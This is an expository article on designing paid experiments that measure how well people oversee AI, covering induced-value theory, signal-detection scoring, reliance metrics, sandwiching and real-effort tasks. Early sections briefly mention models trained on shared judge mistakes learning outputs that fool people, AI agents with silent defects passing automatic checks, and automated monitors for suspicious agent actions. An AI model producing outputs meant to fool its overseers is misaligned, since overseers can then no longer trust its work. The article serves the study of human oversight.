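# Designing incentivized experiments that measure how well people oversee AI

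## What these experiments are for and the concepts they use

In an incentivized experiment on AI oversight, people review an AI system's work and earn money according to how well they review it. In a simple version, a participant reads twenty answers that a chatbot wrote to factual questions. Fifteen are right and five are wrong, and the researcher knows which. The participant judges each answer by thinking or by looking things up, then accepts or rejects it, and earns 25 pence for every correct verdict.

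The participant here is the supervisor, the person who reviews an AI's output or actions and can accept, correct or reject them. The ground truth is the set of verified answers in the researcher's file. The AI's error rate is the share of cases it gets wrong, here a quarter.

At Google DeepMind, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) gave people much the same job in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They recruited 475 participants through Prolific, a website for finding paid research participants, and asked them to judge the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Careful raters had already labelled all 1,918 sentences. The participants' ratings matched those labels 75.1% of the time, while an AI fact-checker that the team had built matched them 87.7% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence score was lowest, the participants' majority vote was right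 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the fact-checker.

### Why developers and governments want the numbers

Developers use human judgements to train, evaluate and monitor AI systems. During training, people rate or compare a model's outputs, and the developer adjusts the model towards the kind they prefer. If judges make mistakes at random, a developer can reduce the error by combining ratings from more judges. This only partly solved the problem for Jain and colleagues, who raised human accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6% by taking a majority vote over the five or six ratings per sentence. Combining ratings does not remove mistakes that judges share, and training on those mistakes rewards a model for outputs that fool people in the same way.

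AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, is largely about these shared, systematic mistakes. It traces them to idiosyncratic priors, limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots. The agenda assumes that each output has a true quality which somebody could in theory establish, and that the model knows more about the task than the people judging it. It also covers auditing. Developers may one day let AI systems do research with little supervision, while automated filters look for suspicious actions. AISI expects that any costly response to such a filter will eventually need a person to confirm it. Nearly all the cases that person reviewed would be fine, which would make it hard to stay attentive enough to catch the rare bad one. AISI therefore wants auditing procedures tested with real people.

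AI agents make this problem more urgent because they carry out long tasks by taking many actions on their own. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that neither testing before release nor reviewing finished outputs reliably catches agents' errors, so someone has to judge the actions while the agent is running. Supervisors' own impressions are a poor guide to how well they oversee agents. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct on some tasks, had a defect that made the automatic checks fail on others, and had a silent defect that passed the checks on the rest. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, while remaining highly confident and going through the steps of checking.

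### Induced value

The reason for attaching money to verdicts comes from Vernon Smith, who won a Nobel Prize in 2002 for helping to found experimental economics. Smith wanted to test theories of markets, which start from how much each buyer wants the good, and nobody can observe that. His solution, published in 1976 as induced value theory, was to have people trade something worthless and promise to redeem it for cash. *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory* (Smith, 1980) describes the usual procedure, in which each buyer gets a private table showing how much the experimenter will pay for one unit, two units and so on. The experimenter then knows what the units are worth to the buyer because the table sets their value. Similarly, a verdict on a chatbot's answer to somebody else's question has little value to the participant until the researcher attaches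 money to it.

The method works only under certain conditions, which Smith set out most fully in 1982, in *Microeconomic Systems as an Experimental Science*. Three of them matter most for payment:

- Nonsatiation: participants always prefer more of the reward to less.
- Saliency: the reward depends on what participants do, and they understand how.
- Dominance: the reward outweighs whatever else participants gain or lose by acting, such as boredom or mental strain.

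Let *a* be the supervisor's action, *M(a)* the resulting payment, and *u* how much the supervisor values a given payment. The researcher chooses *M* but cannot observe *u*. As long as *u* rises with money and acting takes no effort, the action that maximizes *M(a)* also maximizes *u(M(a))*.

If the supervisor receives a flat £5 instead of 25 pence per verdict, *M(a)* is £5 whether they check all twenty answers, check none, or reject every second one. The supervisor would still like more money, but no action brings any, so the payment gives them no reason to prefer one action over another. Their choice then depends on the effort cost, which is the time, attention and forgone alternatives that checking uses up, expressed in money. If a proper check takes two minutes and the supervisor would want 20 pence to make up for them, checking everything leaves the supervisor £5 minus £4, or £1 better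 off, while accepting everything unread leaves them the full £5. Because a flat payment doesn't depend on the action taken, *ExpEcon Methods*, Healy's lecture slides on Smith's conditions, gives the show-up fee as the standard example of a payment that is not salient.

People on flat fees often work hard. *The effects of financial incentives in experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) points out that some people like mental effort, and that they disproportionately volunteer for experiments. But a researcher who pays a flat fee gives up control over how hard people work. If the supervisors miss most of the errors, the researcher can't tell whether the errors were hard to see or whether looking for them wasn't worth the effort.

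A bonus can also fail on saliency, if participants cannot see how to earn it. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) paid 192 people £18.16 each to question a chatbot about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, and told half of them about a possible £6 bonus. A participant would win it if a model imitating their way of questioning the chatbot gained at least ten percentage points on 72 other questions. Nobody won, and knowing about the bonus had no significant effect on accuracy. Participants had no real way of telling whether asking one more question would help them win the £6, so this null result is weak evidence about whether money improves supervision.

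Dominance depends on how large the payment is relative to the effort it has to outweigh. In the earlier example, which pays 25 pence per correct verdict, suppose that a check always reveals the truth. A supervisor who accepts everything gets fifteen verdicts right and earns £3.75. One who checks everything earns £5.00, but the extra £1.25 takes £4 worth of effort. The payment is therefore fully salient but too small for dominance. In this example, the bonus has to exceed 80 pence per correct verdict before checking everything is better for the supervisor than checking nothing.

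Researchers cannot observe the effort cost of thinking and acting. As Smith acknowledged in 1980, they therefore set an action's gross value without knowing its net value. Market experiments addressed this by paying participants a small commission on each trade, five cents in some of Smith's own, to compensate for the effort of trading, but checking an AI's work takes much more effort than calling out a price.

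Healy also lists privacy and parallelism as conditions. Privacy means that participants see only their own payoffs, which keeps envy and competition from affecting their choices. Parallelism means that results from the laboratory also hold outside it. Experiments on oversight may not meet this condition. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers who use agents, describes most of them as artificial verification tasks with proxy measures, disconnected from what supervisors do at work.

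Some economists think that Smith's followers apply his scheme too rigidly. In *Experimental methods* (2026), Gneezy objects that participants arrive with motives of their own, and that money interacts with those motives instead of just outweighing them. For example, people can take a small payment as a sign that the task is unimportant. In an experiment that Gneezy ran with Aldo Rustichini in 2000, participants who received a small payment for answering IQ questions did worse than participants who received none. The objection is fair, and it applies directly to supervision, since many people take some pride in catching a machine's mistake. It doesn't refute the argument about flat fees, but it does mean that a researcher should compare several levels of pay, including none for performance, before assuming that a bonus controls participants' behaviour.

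### Real effort and stated effort

Economists have two ways of handling the hidden cost of effort. One is a stated-effort task, in which participants do no work but choose an effort level from a table, and the researcher deducts the listed price. A stated-effort version of supervision might offer three levels of checking for each answer: none, for free; light, for 5 pence, with a 50% chance of exposing an error if there is one; and thorough, for 20 pence, with a 90% chance. A computer draws the outcome. If the AI is wrong a quarter of the time and each exposed error pays £1, light checking earns an average of 12.5 pence, or 7.5 after the deduction, while thorough checking earns 22.5 pence, or 2.5 after the deduction. The researcher therefore knows that light checking is the best choice for anyone who wants to maximize average earnings, and can see who departs from it.

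In a real-effort task, participants do actual work, such as counting, transcribing or finding the false claim in a paragraph, usually for pay that depends on output. How burdensome they find the work, known as the effort cost, differs from person to person and changes during the session. Gneezy, drawing on a 2018 comparison by Gary Charness and colleagues, gives the example of mazes, which some participants enjoy and others find tedious. Even those who enjoy them may tire of them. However, Gneezy also cites a 2024 study by Dutcher and colleagues that found no difference in behaviour between the two kinds of task after controlling for effort costs.

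It is fairly clear that an experiment meant to measure how well people oversee AI needs to be built around real work. A table of prices is cheap to run and can show whether people respond sensibly to a payment rule, but the researcher has set the probability of noticing a fake citation, so the experiment cannot test whether people would notice one.

### Ability, effort and willingness

Failures in real work are hard to interpret because they can come from a lack of ability, effort, or willingness. Ability is what a supervisor can catch when trying hard, effort is how hard they try, and willingness is whether they act on what they see.

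The distinction between ability and effort follows Camerer and Hogarth's framework, which borrows terms from the theory of the firm. A participant's knowledge and skills are capital, effort is labour, and the task is a production process that may or may not turn labour into results. Their best example is a 1992 experiment by Libby and Lipe, in which participants studied 28 controls that auditors look for in a company. Some participants received a flat $2. The others earned 10 cents per correct item, with a $5 bonus for the top five, and worked about three minutes longer. How much the extra effort helped depended on the task. Pay for performance raised the average number of controls participants recalled from 9.8 to 12.0, but raised the average number they recognized on a list only from 15.8 to 16.3.

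Willingness has no separate place in that framework, presumably because people taking a memory test don't recall an answer and then withhold it. But a supervisor may recognize a wrong answer and still not reject it, since rejecting it can mean writing an explanation, holding up a colleague, or contradicting a system that has been right until then. Dissanayake and colleagues came close to this distinction when they tracked participants from surface checking through proper evaluation and detection to a successful fix. A participant who drops out at the last step has either seen the defect and let it through or tried to fix it and failed.

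A single accuracy score does not show any of this. Suppose three supervisors each review the twenty answers from the opening example and reject none of the correct ones.

| Supervisor | Wrong answers checked | Errors noticed | Errors flagged | Verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lacks the knowledge | 5 | 1 | 1 | 16 of 20 |
| Hardly looks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 16 of 20 |
| Avoids objecting | 5 | 5 | 1 | 16 of 20 |

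The share of errors a supervisor flags equals the share they check, times the share of checked errors they notice, times the share of noticed errors they flag. This is one fifth for each of these people, and all of them score 80%, only five points more than someone who accepts everything unread. But training or better tools would help only the supervisor who lacks the knowledge. Higher pay might help the one who hardly looks, and the one who avoids objecting needs an easier or safer way to say no.

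The experiment has to be designed to separate ability, effort and willingness. To measure ability, a researcher can pay well, lift the time limit and require a check of every answer. To measure effort, the researcher can keep the answers the same and change only the pay, preferably while software records time spent and sources opened. To measure willingness, the researcher can ask supervisors privately how likely each answer is to be wrong and compare that with the verdict they give. The separation will never be perfect, partly because checking is easier for skilled people, so they do more of it.

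### Scalable oversight and sandwiching

Ability is the factor that worries AI safety researchers most, because people may be unable to check systems that outperform them. Scalable oversight is the search for reliable ways to do so. Some researchers call it amplified oversight, since "scalable" can also refer to covering a large number of cases. One proposal is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person judges. Such ideas are hard to test because, if a system outperforms everyone, nobody can score the results.

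*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) adopts a way around this that Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 and called sandwiching. The researcher picks a task on which the model is better than ordinary people and worse than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who only score the result at the end. The non-experts are in the position everyone would be in with a more capable system, except that the experts can tell them afterwards whether they succeeded.

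Their first experiment was a simpler version of the plan in which participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and an existing answer key replaced the experts. Five people answered 100 exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, and another five answered 100 questions about long stories that they had no time to read in full. The researchers dropped one person from each group for scoring too high without help (84% against 57% for the others on the exam questions), because the design doesn't work with participants who already outperform the model. With the model's help, the remaining participants scored about ten percentage points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

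Recchia and colleagues reanalysed those data and reached a less encouraging conclusion. On the exam questions, participants who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to be right. That suggests a simple strategy of answering when you know the answer and otherwise accepting the model's answer. In a hypothetical example, someone who knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest among four options scores 55%. If the model is right 70% of the time on every kind of question, the strategy yields 40% plus 70% of the remaining 60%, which is 82%. The pair outscores both the person and the model, even though the person has caught no errors by examining the model's reasoning. The gain also shrinks as models become able to answer whatever questions their supervisors can.

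In their own experiment, Recchia and colleagues chose questions on which participants knew almost nothing. Participants scored 55% on these two-option questions before consulting the chatbot and 71% afterwards. The chatbot alone was right 75% of the time, so participants would have done better to accept all its answers.

Sandwiching also assumes full effort and full willingness, so every failure must come from a lack of ability. Bowman and colleagues define the non-experts as people who understand the task and are well aligned with its goal, and who lack only skill or knowledge. Researchers running an incentivized experiment cannot assume this about participants hired online for an hour. They have to create those conditions through the payment rule and then check that they hold.

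## Defining and scoring the ability to oversee

Suppose an AI answers 100 true-or-false questions and gets 75 right. A supervisor reviews all the answers, corrects 10 of the 25 errors, and wrongly overturns 5 of the 75 correct answers. Final accuracy is 80%, a modest gain of five points over the AI alone, but the supervisor missed 15 errors and a third of their objections were mistaken.

Two rates describe the supervisor better. The detection rate, the share of AI errors they flag, is 10 out of 25, or 40%. The false-alarm rate, the share of correct answers they wrongly flag, is 5 out of 75, or 6.7%. A more suspicious supervisor who caught 20 errors and overturned 15 correct answers would also end with 80% accuracy, but with a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. Most people would prefer the more suspicious supervisor for screening medical advice.

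If the original supervisor reviews 1,000 cases with only 10 errors, at the same rates they catch 4 errors and wrongly overturn 66 of the 990 correct answers. Their ability hasn't changed, but their accuracy falls to about 93% because there are far more correct answers to overturn. Someone who accepted every answer unread would score 99%.

If the AI's error rate is *e*, the detection rate *D* and the false-alarm rate *F*, then

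accuracy = (1 − *e*) + *eD* − (1 − *e*)*F*.

The supervisor improves on the AI only when *eD* is larger than (1 − *e*)*F*. At a detection rate of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 6.7%, the AI must be wrong more than one time in seven for the supervisor to improve on it. Because accuracy depends on the AI's error rate as well as on the supervisor, it isn't a fair way to compare supervisors across studies with different error rates.

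The supervisor can still be useful when errors are rare. Accuracy weights a missed error and a spoiled answer equally, but catching 4 errors while spoiling 66 answers does more good than harm if a missed error is more than 16.5 times as harmful as a spoiled answer. That is plausible when an agent is about to delete a hospital's records, but not in a trivia quiz.

The example also assumes that anyone who rejects a wrong answer replaces it with the right one. On a true-or-false question, this happens automatically. With four options or a page of code, a supervisor can spot an error but replace it with another error, so the researcher should record flagged errors separately from fixed ones.

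### Sensitivity and criterion

People can raise their detection rate without any skill by flagging more outputs. Signal detection theory, from psychology, separates this general readiness to flag from the ability to tell bad outputs from good ones. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes applying it to human oversight, for unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones.

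The theory assumes that every output gives the supervisor some impression of wrongness. Wrong outputs give a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap. The supervisor flags whatever exceeds a personal threshold. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the two rates are enough to work out the distance between the curves, *d′*, and the position of the threshold, *c*:

*d′* = Φ⁻¹(*D*) − Φ⁻¹(*F*)

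*c* = −½ [Φ⁻¹(*D*) + Φ⁻¹(*F*)]

Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve below which that proportion of the area lies. For the original supervisor, Φ⁻¹(0.40) is −0.25 and Φ⁻¹(0.067) is −1.50, so *d′* is about 1.25 and *c* is about 0.88. A person who flags at random has a *d′* of zero, however often they flag. The suspicious supervisor has the same accuracy score as the original one, but a *d′* of 1.68 and a *c* of zero, so they are better at telling errors from correct work and also more inclined to object.

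The best threshold depends on the error rate and on what each kind of mistake costs. A supervisor should flag an output when the evidence for an error, expressed as a likelihood ratio, exceeds

β = [(1 − *e*) / *e*] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed error).

Under the bell-curve assumption, the matching threshold is *c* = ln(β)/*d′*. If both mistakes cost the same and the AI is wrong a quarter of the time, β is 3 and the best *c* is 0.88, which is already the original supervisor's threshold. If the AI is wrong in only 1% of cases, β rises to 99 and the best *c* to about 3.7, at which point the supervisor would catch roughly one error in 900. A supervisor with this sensitivity who wants to maximize accuracy should therefore, in practice, stop objecting. But if a missed error costs 100 times as much as a false alarm at the same 1% error rate, the supervisor should catch about 74%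 of errors and accept overturning 27% of correct answers.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which develops tests of how well people work with AI, treats overreliance as having a threshold for accepting AI output that is too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as having one that is too strict. Researchers can apply this standard only after they decide what the stakes are and tell the participants.

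The same paper points out that a test that scores only caught errors rewards suspicion. It recommends placing true but surprising statements beside the errors, so that the test penalizes indiscriminate doubt. This matters because a low false-alarm rate means little if none of the correct answers looked doubtful.

Having few errors also makes scores harder to calculate and less precise. A supervisor who catches five out of five has a detection rate of 1, for which Φ⁻¹ is infinite. The usual remedy adds half a case to the hits and one to the total, giving 5.5 out of 6, and does the same for false alarms. The score can then be calculated, but it is still imprecise. Even in the example with 25 errors, a detection rate of 40% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 23% to 59%.

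Signal detection scores have proved useful for comparing ways of presenting an AI's work. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online experiments in which participants validated information that an AI had extracted. Both what participants received before the task and how the information appeared during it affected error detection. Researchers should still publish hit and false-alarm rates alongside *d′*, because *d′* assumes normal distributions and readers with different stakes will want to redo the calculation.

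### Agreement and reliance

Many studies score how often people accept the AI's answer. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* that this score doesn't distinguish people who relied on the AI from people who had reached the same answer independently. To tell them apart, the researcher has to collect each person's answer before showing them the AI's.

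One measure is the switch fraction, which is how often people abandon their first answer for the AI's. For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moved from their first guess divided by the distance between that guess and the AI's figure. Someone who first guesses 40, sees the AI's 60 and settles on 55 has moved 15 of a possible 20, a weight of 0.75.

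Neither measure shows whether it was wise for people to change their answers. To judge that, studies commonly define overreliance as accepting a wrong answer from the AI and underreliance as rejecting a right one. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) shows that this definition leads to contradictions. When a person working with an AI does worse than the AI alone, they would have done better to follow it every time, which suggests they relied on it too little. Yet in several studies where this happened, most of the lost accuracy came from accepting wrong recommendations, which the usual definition counts as overreliance.

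The definition is unfair because it makes a decision's score depend on an outcome the supervisor couldn't know. If an AI is right 95% of the time on some kind of question and the supervisor has nothing better to go on, accepting its answer is sensible even when it turns out to be wrong. A fair standard has to be based on what the supervisor could have achieved with the information they had.

### Comparisons every study needs

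To set that standard for the running example, suppose the supervisor had answered the same 100 questions before seeing the AI's answers and got 65 right. Both were right on 50 questions and both were wrong on 10. They disagreed on the remaining 40, where the AI was right 25 times and the supervisor 15 times. Of those 40 questions, 20 were about local history, where the supervisor was right 15 times, and 20 were about chemistry, where the AI was right every time.

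The best policy is to keep one's own answers on history and take the AI's on chemistry, which yields 50 + 15 + 20 = 85 right answers.

| Comparison | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Human alone | 65 |
| AI alone | 75 |
| Always accepting | 75 |
| Supervisor with the AI | 80 |
| Best use of the available information | 85 |

Comparing 80 with 65 shows that access to the AI helped the person, but the comparison with 75 is needed to tell whether the person helped the AI. Here, the AI alone and a supervisor who always accepts its answers get the same score, because the supervisor saw an ordinary sample of the AI's work. The two scores differ when a researcher adds planted errors, which are known mistakes inserted to measure detection. Accepting everything might then score 70%, even if the AI is 95% accurate in normal use. A supervisor who beats 70% in that study would not necessarily improve on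 the AI in normal use.

Guo and colleagues call the better of the two solo scores the rational baseline. Their rational benchmark is the score of someone who makes the best choice between the two answers in every case. Here the benchmark is ten questions higher than the baseline, which is the most that combining the two answers can add. The supervisor gained five of those ten questions.

Their framework also divides the shortfall by cause. It defines the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the supervisor goes with the AI. In the example, suppose that whenever the supervisor overturned the AI's answer, they returned to their own first answer. The supervisor then accepted the AI's answer in 25 of 40 disagreements, a reliance level of 62.5%, whereas the best policy accepts only 20, or 50%. So the supervisor did over-rely on the AI, by a standard that doesn't use hindsight.

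A supervisor who also overturned only 15 answers, all of them in history, would have averaged 82.5 correct. The drop from 85 to 82.5 is the reliance loss, which comes from accepting too often. The drop from 82.5 to the actual 80 is the discrimination loss, which comes from objecting in the wrong places. Each loss is a quarter of the available ten. Telling this supervisor to be more sceptical would address only the reliance loss.

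Guo and colleagues applied the method to three published experiments:

- Lai and Tan had people spot fake hotel reviews with an AI's help. The AI was so much better than the participants that even ideal use of their judgements would have added very little, so the task was a poor one for studying whether people add anything.
- Bansal and colleagues used law-school admission questions and an AI about as accurate as the participants. People with the AI beat both solo scores. The original paper suspected that explanations hadn't helped because they encouraged overreliance, but the reanalysis found little reliance loss and a large discrimination loss. People accepted roughly the right number of answers and picked the wrong ones.
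- Fogliato and colleagues asked for predictions of whether defendants would be re-arrested, and found no clear difference in accuracy between people who answered before seeing the AI's prediction and people who saw it at once. Measured against the benchmark, those who answered first relied on the AI more appropriately, with slightly more discrimination loss.

The benchmark is harder to calculate from real data than in the example, because texts rarely repeat. Assuming an ideal judge would have known each observed outcome in advance gives a figure that is too high. In the example it would be 90, because someone was right on all but ten questions. Grouping similar cases and finding the best policy for each group gives a more conservative figure, like the 85. Guo and colleagues recommend calculating both and resampling the data to see how much the estimates vary.

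The framework fits oversight badly in one way, because it assumes that the final answer is either the person's first answer or the AI's. A supervisor who checks a source and finds that both were wrong can beat even the figure of 90, and such checking is much of the reason to have a supervisor. In a study that allows research, the benchmark measures only the best use of two opinions. To find out what thorough checking could achieve, a researcher needs a separate condition with generous time and sources.

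### The 2022 sandwiching result and its reanalysis

The choice of baseline makes a large difference to the best-known result in scalable oversight. In the 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, unaided participants averaged 57.2% on the exam questions, as did the model when asked directly. Participants who could talk to the model averaged 75.4%, an apparent gain of 18 points. But when the researchers had the model reason before answering and kept the best of 20 attempts, as judged by another model, it scored 65.6% by itself, which reduced the apparent gain to about ten points. On the long stories, the same method raised the model's score from 59.2% to 66.9%, compared with 76.8% for participants who used the model.

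Those participants had found some of the same tricks, such as asking the model to go through its reasoning. Part of what looks like supervision can therefore be better prompting, so the score for the model alone should come from the strongest practical way of using the model.

The study was informal by the standards of an incentivized experiment. Participants earned at least $20 an hour with no bonus for correct answers, though the researchers thought all the participants made a serious effort. They also learned the right answer after each question, which a real supervisor of an advanced system would not. Even so, the model made them more confident than they should have been. Their combined vote reached the highest confidence the scale allowed on 84 of the exam questions, and 81% of those answers were right.

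Recchia and colleagues found that longer conversations with the model tended to end in worse answers on the exam questions. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before correct answers and 5.6 before wrong ones, and each extra message was associated with 7% lower odds of being right. In a replication with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Participants who reset the conversation, which many had recommended as a way to cross-examine the model, also did worse. Recchia and colleagues add in a later version that accuracy was highest when people sent no messages.

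This pattern fits a strategy of answering when you know and deferring when you don't. It would also appear if hard questions led to longer conversations, so we can't tell from the transcripts whether people used the strategy. But it is simple and would have worked well enough that it may explain much of the gain on the exam questions.

The gain shrinks as models improve. In the earlier example, the person who knows 40% of the answers adds 12 points to an AI that is right 70% of the time. The same person adds 2 points to an AI that is right 95% of the time.

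On the long stories, Recchia and colleagues found no relation between the number of messages and accuracy (4.53 against 4.54). Participants had five minutes for a story of about 5,000 words, so they seldom knew the answer beforehand and the strategy would have been of little use. Yet they beat the model by as much as they did on the exam questions. Several reported asking the model for a quotation and then searching the story for the passage, which is real verification and worked because they had the text to search. The reanalysis doesn't undermine the original result for the long stories.

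*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) offers further evidence that people can do more than defer to an AI. It estimates each person's ability to work with an AI separately from their ability to work alone, adjusting for question difficulty. People working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. They also improved on their solo scores on questions the AI could not solve by itself, where copying its answer would not have helped. The models it tested are well behind those of late 2026, so the method should stay useful for longer than the estimated size of the gain. A study of oversight can use a simple version of this method by collecting people's own answers first, then reporting the detection rate separately for questions they could not answer unaided.

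### How often people improve on the AI

Single experiments like these can have opposite results, and the average across many is discouraging. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. People with an AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

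The average combines two opposite results. People and AI together outperformed either alone when people were better than the AI to begin with (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one team's experiments, which varied the task but kept the interface, participant pool and AI accuracy the same.

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Human with AI |
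|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves over the AI. If this is right, it is bad news for oversight, because the supervisors whom safety researchers worry about are in the same position as the hotel-review participants. Tasks in which people chose among fixed options, as most supervisors do when they accept or reject, showed a loss (*g* = −0.27). Tasks in which people created something showed a gain (*g* = 0.19), but it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Showing people the AI's explanations or its confidence made no significant difference on average.

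Nearly all those experiments predate today's language models, but newer ones show the same pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents search for, read and code studies of generative AI, which produced 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). Combinations did better when people and AI handled separate parts of the job, although the analysis can't show that dividing the work caused the difference. The team checked the agents' coding on only 30 papers for each stage.

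Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a score for the AI alone. The rest could not show whether the person improved on the AI, which is the most important thing to measure in a study of oversight.

The negative averages do not settle how well people can supervise AI. Results varied enormously between experiments in both analyses. Using the better of two noisy solo scores as the baseline also sets the bar slightly too high, particularly in small studies. More importantly, most of these experiments had people use an AI to complete a task and scored the average quality of the outcome. By that measure, a supervisor who stopped the one disastrous action but lowered average accuracy by a point would count as a failure. The meta-analyses do establish that nobody should assume a person in the loop improves the output, so each study has to demonstrate any improvement over the AI's own score.

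### Putting a price on objecting

All these scores combine what supervisors noticed with what they were willing to say. One way to isolate willingness is to make the problem obvious and charge people for objecting. Purcell, Köbis and colleagues (2026), in *Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation*, did this with a die-roll reporting game. Participants acting as principals told an agent, either a person or an AI, how strongly to put profit ahead of accuracy. Dishonest reports earned the principal money at a charity's expense. In a separate study, 300 observers saw the principals' instructions and could pay from their own earnings to flag one. Flagging cancelled the principal's gain in favour of the charity.

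Observers were more likely to flag instructions that were more unethical, and it made no difference whether the instruction was addressed to a person or an AI. Because principals made more unethical requests of AI agents, observers flagged more often in that condition, and the flagging was enough to cancel out the extra harm from delegating to AI.

The design is valuable here because observers could only lose money by flagging. In most oversight experiments a correct flag earns a bonus, so participants may flag just to get it. The observers in this study gave up money to object, which is much better evidence that they cared about the outcome. But they were judging a human's instruction, and they knew a flag would work. Someone who reports a colleague's AI agent may face an argument and then see nothing change.

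A researcher could adapt the method by showing supervisors AI outputs with the errors already pointed out, charging different amounts to flag them, and measuring how quickly flagging falls as the price rises. The set should also include correct outputs, to catch people who flag out of habit. Suppose supervisors flag 80% of the errors pointed out to them, but only 40% of the errors in the ordinary task at the same price. If they are equally willing to flag an error they know about in both tasks, they must have noticed about half the errors in the ordinary task, since 80% of 50% is 40%.

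That estimate is probably too low. People who find an error themselves are less sure of it than people who have had it pointed out, and may reasonably hesitate to pay for an objection that could be wrong. Asking people to rate privately how likely each answer is to be wrong would help separate that doubt from reluctance to object.

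## How economists build and test real-effort tasks

Researchers measure effort by changing the pay and seeing whether the work changes. Economists have done this for decades with small, dull tasks, and often the work stays the same. Participants may be indifferent to money, but they may also already be trying as hard as they can, or trying harder may not produce any more output. It would be just as hard to interpret an oversight experiment in which a bigger bonus didn't change the detection rate. This problem is easier to understand in tasks much simpler than checking an AI's work.

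### The main tasks

| Task | What participants do | What the researcher controls | What stays uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers | Add up short lists of numbers | Length of the lists, number of digits | Arithmetic skill, liking or dread of maths |
| Counting zeros | Count the zeros in a block of zeros and ones | Size of the block | Boredom, guessing after losing count |
| Decoding letters | Turn letters into numbers with a key | Length of the words, how often the key changes | Memory for the key |
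| Transcribing distorted text | Type out blurred or warped characters | Amount of distortion | Typing speed, legibility of each image |
| Moving sliders | Drag markers to the middle of their scales | An identical screen in every round | Dexterity, practice, the wish to beat one's own score |
| Catching balls | Click to move a tray under falling balls | Reward per ball, price per click, speed of the balls | Concentration, timing of the clicks |

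Researchers have also had people solve mazes, fill envelopes and crack walnuts. Many of these tasks began as tools for studying something else. Muriel Niederle and Lise Vesterlund used addition in 2007 to study whether women avoid competition, and David Gill and Victoria Prowse invented the slider task for a 2012 paper on disappointment. None of the six tasks takes more than a few minutes to explain. However, AI systems can now do most of them, which is a problem for studies run online.

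### What makes a task suitable

The most important test of a real-effort task is whether output responds to pay. In *The Slider Task*, Araujo, Carbone and colleagues (2015) propose that researchers show this by paying separate groups different rates, and that the resulting difference in output should be large compared with variation from ability and learning. The other properties economists look for mostly help a task meet this standard, either by reducing that variation or by removing non-monetary reasons to work.

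A good real-effort task depends little on prior skill. If output mainly reflects how much maths people did at school, differences between participants make the effect of pay hard to see. *A Novel Computerized Real Effort Task Based on Sliders* (Gill and Prowse, 2013) uses a task that requires no knowledge, but people still differ in how quickly they can place a slider. Experimenters often begin with a round at the same pay for everyone to get a baseline for each participant.

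Practice also raises output. Gill and Prowse's participants averaged 22.2 sliders in the first paid round and 26.3 in the tenth, although the average prize did not change. A researcher who raised the pay halfway through such a session could easily mistake learning for a response to money. Unpaid practice rounds and randomizing the order of pay levels both help.

Guessing is a problem because it lets people earn without doing the work. Someone who loses count of the zeros near the end of a block can enter a likely number and move on, but people can't position a slider by guessing. Rounds should also be equally difficult, or output will vary for reasons unrelated to effort. The slider screen is the same every time, whereas one maze or anagram may be much harder than the next.

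Small equipment details can undo this control. Gill and Prowse removed the scroll wheels from their mice and unplugged the keyboards, because both make a slider easier to move. They also staggered the sliders so that nobody could line one up by copying the one above.

If people enjoy a task enough to do it for nothing, they already work at full effort, so paying them more cannot raise their output. A task can also be so unpleasant that people give up at any pay rate the researcher can afford.

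### Why higher pay may not raise output

Araujo and colleagues write the participant's problem in a form that fits all these tasks. Let *w* be the pay per unit of output, *e* the participant's effort on a scale from 0 to 1, *f(e)* the output it produces, and *c(e)* the effort cost in money. The participant chooses the *e* that maximizes

*w f(e)* − *c(e)*.

Unless the best choice is 0 or 1, it satisfies *w f′(e)* = *c′(e)*, which means that the pay from a little more effort just covers its cost. Differentiating this condition gives the change in output, *Y*, for a small change in pay:

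d*Y*/d*w* = *f′(e)*² / [*c″(e)* − *w f″(e)*].

Output barely changes when *f′* is small, because extra effort then produces little. It also barely changes when *c″* is large, because the marginal cost of effort then rises steeply. Participants may want the extra money but increase their effort only slightly, because working any harder would not be worth the higher rate.

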